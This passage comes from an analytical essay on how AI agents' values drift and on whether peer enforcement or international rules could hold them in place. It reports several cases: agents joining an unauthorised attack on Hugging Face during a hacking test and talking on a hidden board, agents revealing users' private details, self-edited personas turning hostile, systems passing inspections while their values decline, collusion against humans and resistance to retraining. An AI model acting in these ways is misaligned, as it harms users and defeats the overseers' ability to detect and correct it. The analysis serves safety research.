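It is debatable whether this agent's values changed or it only acquired a false belief about what its employer wanted. Customers and shareholders would see the same refunds either way. The difference matters more for the remedy, because a company can erase a memory much more easily than undo retraining. But erasing the memory also erases the useful things the agent has learned, so a company that resets its agents often may lose business to one that doesn't.

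The experiments on tools are weaker evidence of drift. Agents created and reused tools in unsafe ways in 65.5% of cases on average, but that looks more like careless programming than a change in their goals.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from another model's output when the output appears to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure:

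1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
3. They trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts 100 times each.

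A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. After that training, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of its answers under its standard instructions.

Cloud and colleagues found this only when teacher and student shared a base model. Their mathematical explanation is, roughly, that the teacher's trait is a small shift in how the model computes, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student with the same starting weights can best imitate those numbers by shifting in a similar way, so it acquires the trait too. A model with different starting weights would learn to imitate the numbers in some other way.

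These results suggest that subliminal learning would mostly pass traits down one company's line of models, but later evidence is mixed. Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. When they questioned the student without the standard instructions, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on to the weights and takes less computing power.

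In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect even when they trained all the weights, although they used a much smaller model. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group did, and how much its preference typically rose in those cases.

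| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

So a shared base model isn't strictly necessary, but without one the effect is usually small, at least when the student learns from numbers.

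Preferences passed from teacher to student more consistently under another method, which developers increasingly use. The student writes text, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. A teacher's preference for bears reached the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is easier to explain than the transfer through numbers, because the teacher's probabilities can reveal its preference for bears even when the text never mentions them. The effect fell sharply when Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation.

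These results are still some way from showing that values spread between models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that an experiment with an owl-loving teacher model can't distinguish a student that comes to prefer owls from one that is just more likely to mention them, so the term *subliminal learning* may overstate the effect. Nobody knows whether a commitment to honesty would spread or fade in the same way. But the results do show that checking training data and removing objectionable content isn't a reliable safeguard. A developer would also need to know which model produced the data, and may have no way to examine that model if it belongs to another company. One modest use for international standards would be to require developers to record which models produced their training data.

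### How agents settle on a convention

Agents can also influence one another without retraining, through what they read and remember. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model, play a naming game. Two agents at a time each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five games but was not told it belonged to a group.

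Every group settled on a single letter that nobody had chosen for them. Three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds, and a group of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is consistent with chance. The bias appeared after agents had failed to match each other's choices. An agent that had tried M and then Q without success went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this accumulated until M became the group's usual choice. Testing each agent before it met the others would have missed this bias.

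Ashery and colleagues then tested how easily a settled convention could change. They added agents that always used the other letter, whatever anyone else did. The number needed to convert the rest varied enormously:

- For Llama 3, 2% was enough in one case, which is a single agent in a group of 48.
- For Llama 2, one convention held until 67% of the group was committed to the alternative.
- Llama 3.1 abandoned its weaker convention with no committed agents at all.

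Experiments on people have found a threshold of around 25%. The very low thresholds for AI occurred where agents already leaned towards the letter the minority was promoting, so they were easier to win over.

The agents had no reason to care which letter won, and they earned points for agreeing. An agent with a value such as honesty is supposed to keep it even when everyone around it lies. The experiment is therefore better evidence about habits that depend on what others do, such as how agents format messages or divide up work, than about values. Some norms fall between habits and values. If agents report safety problems only because other agents do, a few that consistently don't report might be able to end the practice.

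### Whether discussion changes what agents stand for

Other experiments use opinions instead of letters. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, assigned agents to opposite sides of a policy dispute. They tested five models without discussion, and every agent stayed on its side for 20 rounds. Once the agents could talk, the results depended on the model. GPT-4.1 agents remained in separate camps, Claude Sonnet 5 agents partly did, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents gave up their assigned positions.

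The researchers had assigned these roles, so an agent that drops its role may be returning to the outlook it acquired in training. The result therefore doesn't show that the newest models have the least stable values. Similarly, *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) notes that a group may move towards one side because that side argued better or because the model was already closer to it. If the second explanation is right, the result is bad news for a company that sets its agents' values through instructions, but fairly good news for one that relies on training.

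A result in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) fits this explanation. After one round with extremist agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents had moved 2.5 points towards the extremists' values, nearly as far as the other models (2.8 to 2.9). By the fifth round, they were only 0.9 points from where they had begun. In the same study's financial crisis scenario, however, agents moved further towards the extremists in every round.

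A group of agents can fail to have the intended values even when its members' values drift little. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), at most 6.4% of simulated people changed their values during their conversations, but the overall mix of values still ended up distorted. The study measured drift relative to each agent's first two conversations, so an agent that consistently misrepresented its assigned values from the start would count as stable.

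Mixing models from different companies seems to change their conduct a little. *Emergence World* (2026) ran agents together in a simulated world for an extended period. Claude agents broke no rules among themselves, but in mixed groups they broke one in about 0.04% of their actions, or one action in 2,500. That rate could rest on very few cases. Gemini agents' violation rate fell from 5.3% among themselves to 4.2% in mixed groups. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations, and the model an agent ran on affected its conduct far more than which other models were present.

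### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in early 2026 and provided a much larger test. It had over two million registered agents within weeks, according to *Got a Secret?* (2026). Agents post, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for signs that belonging to this society changed its members. They used software that represents the meaning of a post as a list of numbers, so that posts about similar things have similar numbers. They found almost nothing:

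- The posts in the second half of an agent's history were much like those in the first half, especially for very active agents, and the small changes had no common direction.
- An agent's next ten posts didn't resemble its popular posts any more than its unpopular ones. Shuffling the votes at random gave almost the same result.
- Agents didn't write more like a post after commenting on it than they had before.

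Li and colleagues describe this as interaction without influence. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) offers a plausible reason: an agent's behaviour mostly follows a file describing its personality, so other agents' reactions have little effect unless something changes the file. Some agents are allowed to edit this file themselves, which in documented cases has led to personality drift and hostile behaviour.

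*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that a closed society of agents that keeps learning from its own output will inevitably become less safe, since nothing from outside corrects its errors. It cites examples of unsafe behaviour on Moltbook as evidence. But Moltbook isn't closed in this sense, because people set up the agents and AI companies train the models they run on. Selected examples of bad behaviour also can't show that behaviour is getting worse, since a large network would contain some from the start.

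The study by Li and colleagues is better evidence about Moltbook, though it doesn't settle the matter either. Their method mainly detects changes in what agents write about. If an agent started lying about cryptocurrency after months of writing honestly about it, its posts would look much the same by this measure. The average change could also be close to zero even if a minority of agents changed a lot.

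An agent can also do harm without changing permanently. *Got a Secret?* describes agents revealing private details about their users' families and histories, unasked, just from seeing other agents do something similar. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), ideas designed to spread themselves spread through small groups of agents and turned them towards goals unrelated to their work. Most of the spread came directly from the first affected agent, and it weakened when the idea had to pass through more intermediaries. This would make a large outbreak harder, unless one agent can address thousands of others at once.

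### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case of a goal spreading among AI agents is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities and meant to keep them separate. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

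METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers. Agents adopted one another's interpretations of the task, so an idea about what the test really required became a shared project, though some agents refused to take part.

The refusals show that exposure to a bad idea doesn't determine what an agent will do. But a system can still do a great deal of damage if some agents refuse and 700 others don't. An agent can also refuse without raising the alarm. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July.

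Chassang suggests that ideas, rather than agents, multiplied in this case. If so, rules that limit how fast agents can reproduce or how much computing power they can buy may not be enough, since a goal can spread through a population whose size never changes. Limits on who can send messages to whom would be more relevant.

It is unclear whether the agents' values changed in any lasting way. A goal that exists only in messages and memories disappears when a developer deletes them and restarts the model. Such a goal could become permanent if a developer trained the next model on records of successful runs without noticing what had made them successful. The experiments on self-training suggest that this could happen by accident, though nobody has shown that it has.

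### Systems that could guard their own values

The experiments strongly suggest that being digital is not enough to make AI systems keep their values. Some current systems sometimes lose safe behaviour after retraining or with a few pages of memory, though ordinary contact on Moltbook seems to have changed very little. None of the experiments gives an average loss per generation that could be used in the Price equation, because they measure different things over different periods, and hardly any follow a model through several successors.

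The experiments also mostly involve agents that were not trying to protect their values. A more capable system might notice that a memory was leading it astray, or ask an unchanged copy of itself to review its decisions. It might refuse to train a successor on data from a source it didn't trust. Finnveden and colleagues are writing about this kind of system, and experiments on today's agents can't show that it would fail.

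Still, more capable models haven't reliably been more stable so far. In the tests with misleading work records, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most easily misled of seven leading models and GPT-5 the least, though both were strong models at the time. A system that tried to check its successors would also need to do more than ask a model about its preferences, because the answer isn't enough to predict what its students will prefer. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to quite different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference.

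Guarding a system's values also conflicts with correcting them. A system that can resist a manipulative message from a rival may be able to resist retraining by its developer. This resistance is welcome if the system's values are good and the developer's request is bad, but very dangerous if the values are bad and the request is good. Anthropic's request that Claude not preserve its own traits in other models makes sense for this reason, but it leaves people to prevent drift through testing.

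Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that keeping values fixed would be a mistake even if it worked, because a value written down today can stop fitting the world that AI creates. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later it becomes able to produce clear, convincing explanations that have little to do with how it reached its decision. It still satisfies the old description, and its value hasn't drifted, but users no longer get what they wanted from transparency. Spizzirri thinks the danger begins when a set of values stops responding to the process it governs.

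This is a good objection to freezing a list of principles. It applies less clearly to storing a whole mind that understands what the principles were for, since such a mind could recognise that a fake explanation defeats the purpose. But that mind would still apply its makers' concepts, and Spizzirri expects some concepts to change too much for that to work. He leaves open whether anyone can build systems whose values develop safely.

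The customer service agent that learned to hand out refunds was also responding to the process it governed, so being open to revision can't be enough. Someone also has to decide which revisions to keep. A company can do this for its own agents if it will pay for varied tests and occasional resets. It has much less control when its agents work alongside other companies' agents, or when it trains on what those agents write. The case for common rules on testing, records and communication is strongest in these situations, though these rules would require much less power than a world authority would have.

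## Whether AI systems can hold one another to shared values

Common rules on testing and records need someone to enforce them, and AI systems might do some of that work themselves through peer enforcement, which means upholding a norm by refusing to deal with systems that break it. For example, a system that cares about people could refuse to deal with systems that don't. If enough systems did this, a system that dropped its good values would lose its business partners, and there would be less need for a world authority.

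Chassang uses his simulated farms to study how long peer enforcement can last. People write the first constitutions and then have no further control, so the AI systems have to keep one another in line.

### Which rules survive competition

Half the farms grow barley, half grow hops, and making beer requires both. Each round, every farm meets a random farm of the other kind. The two farms read each other's constitutions before deciding whether to trade, and neither gets any beer unless both agree. Each farm then divides any beer it gets between humans and expansion.

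In the mathematical version, a completed trade gives each farm one unit of beer, and s is the share that a farm with good values sends to humans. If s is one half, a selfish farm that trades as often as a good one has twice as much to invest. But a selfish farm that nobody trades with has nothing to invest.

Altruists give to humans and trade with anyone, so a single selfish farm finds as many trading partners as they do. Because the selfish farm doesn't give to humans, it invests more, and its type takes over.

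Enforcers also give to humans, but they trade only with farms that give, so a selfish newcomer can't find a partner. This protection can fail because nobody checks whether farms follow the trading rule. A farm that gives to humans but trades with anyone does just as well as the enforcers. Such farms can become common by chance, and then selfish farms have partners again. Adding a rule to trade only with enforcers doesn't solve the problem, because nobody checks for that rule either. Chassang proves that any finite chain of such rules can fail in this way, starting with the last rule. An all-selfish population is stable, however, because a lone altruist grows more slowly than its neighbours and a lone enforcer has nobody to trade with.

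Norm enforcers refuse to trade with any farm whose rules are weaker than their own, including any farm that lacks this rule. Suppose a fraction ε of farms break the norm. A norm enforcer meets another norm enforcer with probability 1 − ε and invests a fraction 1 − s of its beer, so it grows in proportion to (1 − s)(1 − ε). A farm that breaks the norm can trade only with others that do, so it grows at most in proportion to ε. Norm enforcers grow faster as long as ε is below (1 − s)/(2 − s), which is one third when s is one half.

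Once selfish farms exceed a third, they grow faster and the norm enforcers die out. To return, norm enforcers would have to get from a single farm to more than two-thirds of the population by luck. If constitutions keep changing at random, both kinds of takeover eventually happen, but selfish takeovers are easier. When changes are very rare and equally likely in both directions, the long-run share of norm enforcers among N farms is:

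**(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1))**

With s = 0.5 and N = 10, (1 − s)^(N−1) is 1/512, so the long-run share of norm enforcers is 1/513, or about 0.2%. One selfish farm among nine norm enforcers has a 2.6% chance of taking over, while one norm enforcer among nine selfish farms has a 0.005% chance. Under a less demanding norm, in which farms give 10%, the long-run share of norm enforcers among ten farms rises to about 28%.

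However, the long run can be extremely long. Among ten farms, about one selfish newcomer in 38 takes over. Among 100 farms, only about one in 3 × 10¹⁷ does, so a large population of norm enforcers could be safe for any period people care about if selfish farms appear one at a time. The population is in danger when many constitutions change together, which a bad update to a shared model could cause.

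Chassang's remedy is the pragmatic enforcer, a farm that changes its behaviour depending on how common its type is. In the minority, it acts like a selfish farm, trading with anyone and giving humans nothing, so it grows as fast as the selfish farms do. As pragmatic enforcers become more common, they first start refusing selfish partners and later start giving to humans, so that in a large majority they act like norm enforcers. Chassang proves that with suitable thresholds, all farms are pragmatic enforcers at least half of the time in the long run.

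That is a minimum. Suppose ten pragmatic enforcers refuse selfish partners once they make up half the population, begin giving at 85%, and give the full half of their beer at 95%. Their long-run share is then about 99% if constitutions gain good principles as often as they lose them. Chassang thinks losses are more likely, because a principle can weaken in many more ways than it can reappear. If losses are a hundred times as likely as gains, the share falls to about 49%.

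Humans also get nothing until pragmatic enforcers hold 85% of the farms. People could starve while waiting for the majority to recover.

### A hundred farms run by a language model

Chassang then had an OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, make the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. All farms in a run started with the same constitution, and he ran each constitution ten times. Each round, 40 farms died and new ones inherited the constitutions of the farms that won their plots.

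All the constitutions began with a rule to return at least half the beer to humans. The exception was that pragmatic enforcers returned only 30% after trading with a partner that hadn't committed to giving. Enforcers rejected partners that didn't commit to giving at least 40%. Norm enforcers also rejected partners that weren't selective in the same way. Pragmatic enforcers relaxed these restrictions whenever average giving in the previous round was below 40%.

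| Starting constitution | Average share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Total beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The order matches the theory, but giving declined in all four cases. Over the last 20 rounds, it averaged about 6% for the first three constitutions. Norm enforcers refused so many trades that humans received only 2% more beer from them than from ordinary enforcers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Pragmatic enforcers gave humans about 25% more than norm enforcers did, though the evidence for that difference is borderline. The order was the same when Chassang used a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, but in one of two single runs with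 gpt-5-mini, ordinary enforcers did better than norm enforcers.

Few constitutions became openly selfish, because their promises to humans weakened gradually. Many farms kept refusing trades after giving had mostly stopped, so enforcement can outlast the norm it was meant to protect.

The simulation doesn't show how much of the decline was due to competition. Each round, there was a one in four chance that the model would rewrite one of a farm's ten slots for principles from scratch. Any given principle therefore had a 2.5% chance of being rewritten per round, and only about 8% would survive 100 rounds even if all farms grew equally fast. If farms gave half their beer until the model overwrote the rule about humans and nothing afterwards, average giving would be about 18%, not far above the altruists' 13.9%. This estimate is crude because a rewritten principle may still mention humans, but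 it suggests that rewriting rather than competition could account for much of the decline. If so, protecting one sentence from revision might help as much as peer enforcement. The differences between constitutions are better evidence because all of them faced the same rewriting.

A run in which farms expanded at random would help separate the two causes. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included such a comparison. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their written instructions, and altered copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those of bankrupt agents. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when the market fined wrong answers, but fell to 10% when it charged for the length of answers and ignored mistakes. With random replacement, accuracy rose from 38% to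 67%, which may have been chance.

No agent knew the market's rules or received feedback, so selection changed the group without any agent deciding to change. Accuracy also collapsed, even though nobody rewarded mistakes, because agents that wrote less reasoned less. AI systems that check one another only for a promise to humans could miss such a loss.

### What the farms assume

Peer enforcement depends on seeing what partners value. Suppose a norm requires a share s of each farm's output, and a selfish farm can pass for a norm enforcer with probability f. Surrounded by norm enforcers, the selfish farm completes a fraction f of its trades and invests everything, while the enforcers complete nearly all of theirs and invest 1 − s. The selfish farm gains an advantage if f is greater than 1 − s, so its disguise has to work more than half the time if the norm requires half of output, and more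 than 90% of the time if the norm requires 10%. Norms that require less are therefore much easier to enforce.

A real system could also display an excellent constitution without following it. Chassang notes that outsiders would struggle to confirm that Claude applies its published constitution in every important decision, and that a full check might expose trade secrets. Independent auditors, though an outside institution, could do some of this checking. Trading partners could choose auditors they trust without a world authority.

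The farms also can't make beer alone. If a shunned farm could produce more than 1 − s of its usual output by itself, it would still outgrow the farms that enforce the norm. Chassang accepts that peer enforcement fails if a few large, integrated producers come to dominate. Competition law might prevent that, but the farms can't do so themselves.

Chassang chose the high rates of death and rewriting to save money on the simulations. Real developers could change their systems more slowly, or require human approval before an agent alters a central principle. Either measure would give peer enforcement more time to work, because fewer systems would break the norm at once. But developers that skipped the approval step could adapt faster, so a shared rule on such changes might be necessary.

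Every run also began with unanimous agreement, whereas real developers write different constitutions. When a norm reduces output by half, its enforcers must make up more than two-thirds of the population before they start to win. When it reduces output by a tenth, they need about 53%. Peer enforcement can't create the initial majority, but developers might reach 53% through a voluntary standard.

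Chassang suggests that AI agents could also recognise harmful behaviour in other agents, preserve the evidence and report it, much as governments fighting insurgents depend on information from the surrounding population. Reporting would address the problem seen in the Hugging Face incident, where some agents refused to take part but the attack went ahead. It can work even if there are too few honest agents for a boycott to matter, but only if somebody outside the group acts on the reports.

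### How real models treat shared resources

Chassang gave his agents their norms at the start. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents could develop their own norms. In one of three similar scenarios, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The remaining fish double each month, up to that limit, so the group can safely catch 50 tons a month. If the stock falls below five tons, the fish die out. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it.

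Most of the 15 models failed to sustain any resource for 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53.3% of its runs. Its success rate fell to 33.3% when a greedy newcomer joined after three months, though in one run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. The drop amounts to three runs, since there were only 15 in each case. Overuse was 21% lower when the agents could talk to one another, but they had no way to exclude anyone.

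These models are now old. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let eight newer ones make laws for the same kind of lake. The agents wrote laws as short programs, voted on them, and were bound by those that passed. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds with no agent starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them, although the gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, laws barely helped, with the share at 0% without them and 2.5% with them.

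The agents often proposed expelling a member, but when the ballot showed who would go, such laws passed only 1.6% of the time. When Rehm held many votes on the same expulsion law, it passed 8% of the time if the preview named the victim and 55% if the removal would happen later. Agents may be poor at imposing the harshest penalties on each other. But the agents facing expulsion hadn't necessarily done anything wrong, so reluctance to expel them may be a sign of good values. Chassang's farms readily used a much milder penalty, refusing to trade.

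A treasury of 100 units raised the success rate under scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because agents voted to share it out and so did not need to expel anyone. A group with a reserve may find it easier to keep its norms in hard times than one that has to rely on punishment.

### Cooperation over many generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes the closest early parallel to Chassang's farms. In each round of its game, one agent decides how much to give another, and the recipient gets double that amount. No two agents meet twice, so an agent has to judge a stranger by what the stranger and the stranger's earlier partners did. After 12 rounds, the six richest of the 12 agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

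Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents. First-generation agents gave an average of 50–54% of their resources in those three groups, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Five groups are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern resembles Chassang's, in which norm enforcers need a starting majority.

Vallinder and Hughes also let agents spend some of their own resources to reduce another agent's by twice that amount. Groups of Claude agents did better with this option, though they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer resources. Vallinder and Hughes note that new Claude agents often started out more generous than the survivors they learned from, so a bias in how the model writes strategies may explain part of the growth in cooperation.

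Later work shows that peer enforcement depends on what agents can see. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three newer models wrote strategies for games about shared resources, some with instructions to be selfish and some to help the group. Simulated users then copied whichever setups earned more. In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish agents, and total earnings fell to 4–23% of the possible range. In groups of four, total earnings stayed at 57–91%. Players saw how many others had cooperated but not which ones, so no player could refuse to deal with those who hadn't. The result therefore shows the effect of competition only where peer enforcement is impossible.

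In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation. They told six models, most of them from 2025, to maximise their own points in four games where each player gains by cheating. In the table, 0% is what players earn when everyone cheats, and 100% is what they earn when everyone cooperates. The last column gives results for a simulated population that shifts towards the models that earn most.

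| Arrangement | Average result | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Playing the same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with a record of what each did | 32% | Not tested |
| New partners, with a record of their partners' conduct too | 23% | Not tested |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

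Competition can strengthen cooperation if the rules make cheating unprofitable. But norm enforcers need to know whom their partners deal with as well as what their partners do, and in these games that extra information seems to have made cooperation worse. Contracts worked best, but only because the experimenters enforced every payment. Outside a laboratory, enforcement usually requires a court or a similar institution.

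### Programs that can read each other

AI systems may be able to make promises that people can't, because each could inspect the other's code before acting. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and AIs has the same structure.

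Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing. A player could submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit this program, the two copies cooperate, and neither player could do better by submitting something else. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. It is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even adding a comment to one program would make the two cheat each other.

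*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a more flexible method, a program called FairBot that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

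FairBots can cooperate even if their code differs, and no opponent can exploit them. AI systems that enforce norms on their peers by insisting on rules exactly like their own have the same weakness as programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves. Two companies could give their systems equally good norms in slightly different words, and the systems might refuse to deal with each other. A shared standard that specified which differences matter could prevent this.

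Putting the idea into practice is harder. In a 2013 tournament between programs that could read each other's code, the top finishers ignored it because analysing it was so unreliable, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). Language models are better at the task, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) finds that they write programs that read an opponent's code and adapt to it. But those programs are short, and nobody can yet prove how a large neural network will behave in every negotiation. For now, AI systems would have to leave such promises to simpler programs that act for them.

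### Merging goals by bargaining

Two AI systems that could verify each other might go further and merge. Suppose they control 100 units of resources between them. A war would destroy 20 units and give each an even chance of taking the remaining 80, so each would expect to gain 40 from fighting. If they make a deal, they can divide all 100.

A standard solution, from the mathematician John Nash, is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. Here that means splitting equally the 20 units they save by not fighting, so each gets 50. If one side had a three-in-four chance of winning the war, the fallbacks would be 60 and 20, and the deal would give them 70 and 30. The stronger side gets more because it would do better without a deal.

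Two AI systems that strike a bargain could build a joint successor to carry it out, but they would have to choose its goal carefully. Suppose one system wants paperclips, the other wants staplers, and a paperclip takes as much metal as a stapler. A successor that maximised 0.7 times the number of paperclips plus 0.3 times the number of staplers would make only paperclips, so the deal would have to reserve metal for each goal. Both systems would also need to check that the successor really had the agreed goal, which is the same problem auditors face with constitutions.

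Such a merger could end competition between the two systems, and with it the selection between their values. If every powerful system joined, they would form a singleton without anyone having to impose it by force.

### Humans who are not party to the deal

Neither program equilibrium nor bargaining protects people who aren't among the players. FairBot cooperates only when it can prove from its opponent's code that the opponent will cooperate with it, and humans have no code for it to read. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against any program that always cooperates. They count this as an improvement because only the two players' scores matter in the game. PrudentBot's rule would be bad for humans who could no longer punish anyone.

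Bargaining has the same gap. Suppose people live on five units of resources that the merged AI could take. Each of the original systems would gain from taking them, and the people who would lose have no part in the bargaining. Tewolde and colleagues prove that their contracts can support any outcome that is better for every player than the starting outcome. Agreements to fix prices or to take farmland from people can meet that condition.

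People are safer if one of the parties cares about them. In the deal that splits 100 units 70 to 30, even the weaker system could use part of its own share to protect people's five units. But a system that cares about people also gives its rivals something to threaten, and it may have to make concessions to keep people safe.

Peer enforcement can also uphold a norm against helping humans. In Chassang's model, norm enforcers that give away half their beer can resist selfish invaders that make up as much as a third of the population. If the norm required them to give up nothing, they could resist invaders that make up as much as half. Systems that all refused to deal with anyone who gave to humans would therefore be harder to dislodge than systems that required giving. Vallinder and Hughes leave open how to build agents that learn to cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude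 against people.

People could try to gain a say in agreements among AI systems by having AI systems negotiate for them, or by keeping control of something the other systems need. The law could also void agreements that harm outsiders and require AI systems to keep their agreements readable by human inspectors. Systems that gain from a harmful agreement have little reason to enforce that law against themselves, so someone outside the agreement would have to enforce it.

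## Whether global governance can be built, and whether it would stay true to its purpose

People can't count on AI systems to uphold rules that protect outsiders, so governments may have to enforce those rules. But most proposals for international AI governance aim instead to stop anyone from building a system too powerful to control. To control value drift, governments would have to monitor deployed systems for years and influence which of them grow.

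### What rules against drift would have to cover

A monitor would have to detect drift before anyone could correct it. This would mean tracking how deployed systems behave and weighting the results by how much each system produces. Suppose a population of millions of AI systems has the growth rates from the 100-system example, so that givers produce half of all output at the start, 49.6% after one period and 45% after 12. Inspectors pick systems at random, with probability proportional to output, and can tell givers from non-givers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall after one period, at the usual 5% significance level, they would have to examine about 220,000 systems at the start and another 220,000 one period later. If they waited 12 periods, they would need to examine only about 1,600 each time.

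Inspections also don't have to be fully reliable. If inspectors mistake one giver in ten for a non-giver, and one non-giver in ten for a giver, they need to inspect only about 1.6 times as many systems as they would if they made no errors. It would be much worse if systems learned to pass the inspection, because the measured share of givers could then stay at 50% while the true share fell.

Monitors would also have to find the systems. A developer can test the model it serves to customers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, copy it and run it without telling anybody. A survey that left out these copies would miss the least supervised systems.

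Noticing drift doesn't stop it. Rules have to reduce the growth advantage of systems that neglect people in order to counter selection, and they have to govern retraining, memory and contact between systems in order to limit changes in transmission. They must also apply in every country whose systems compete with one another.

### Why training is easier to check than behaviour

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is among the most detailed treaty drafts available. It proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and supervision.

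Inspectors could check this by tracking chips. Large training runs take thousands of specialised chips, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML produces. Under the draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors might not have to look at the models. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run.

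Even these limits would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, 16 chips could do what once took 432. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous, and they don't know how hard the second task would be.

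Value drift mostly requires the second kind of check, because changing a model takes very little computing power. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one) in the training text. Retraining a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a thousandth of the level at which supervision begins. Sixteen H100 chips could do it in about six minutes. The coding agent described earlier became less safe without any retraining, just from notes on its own past work.

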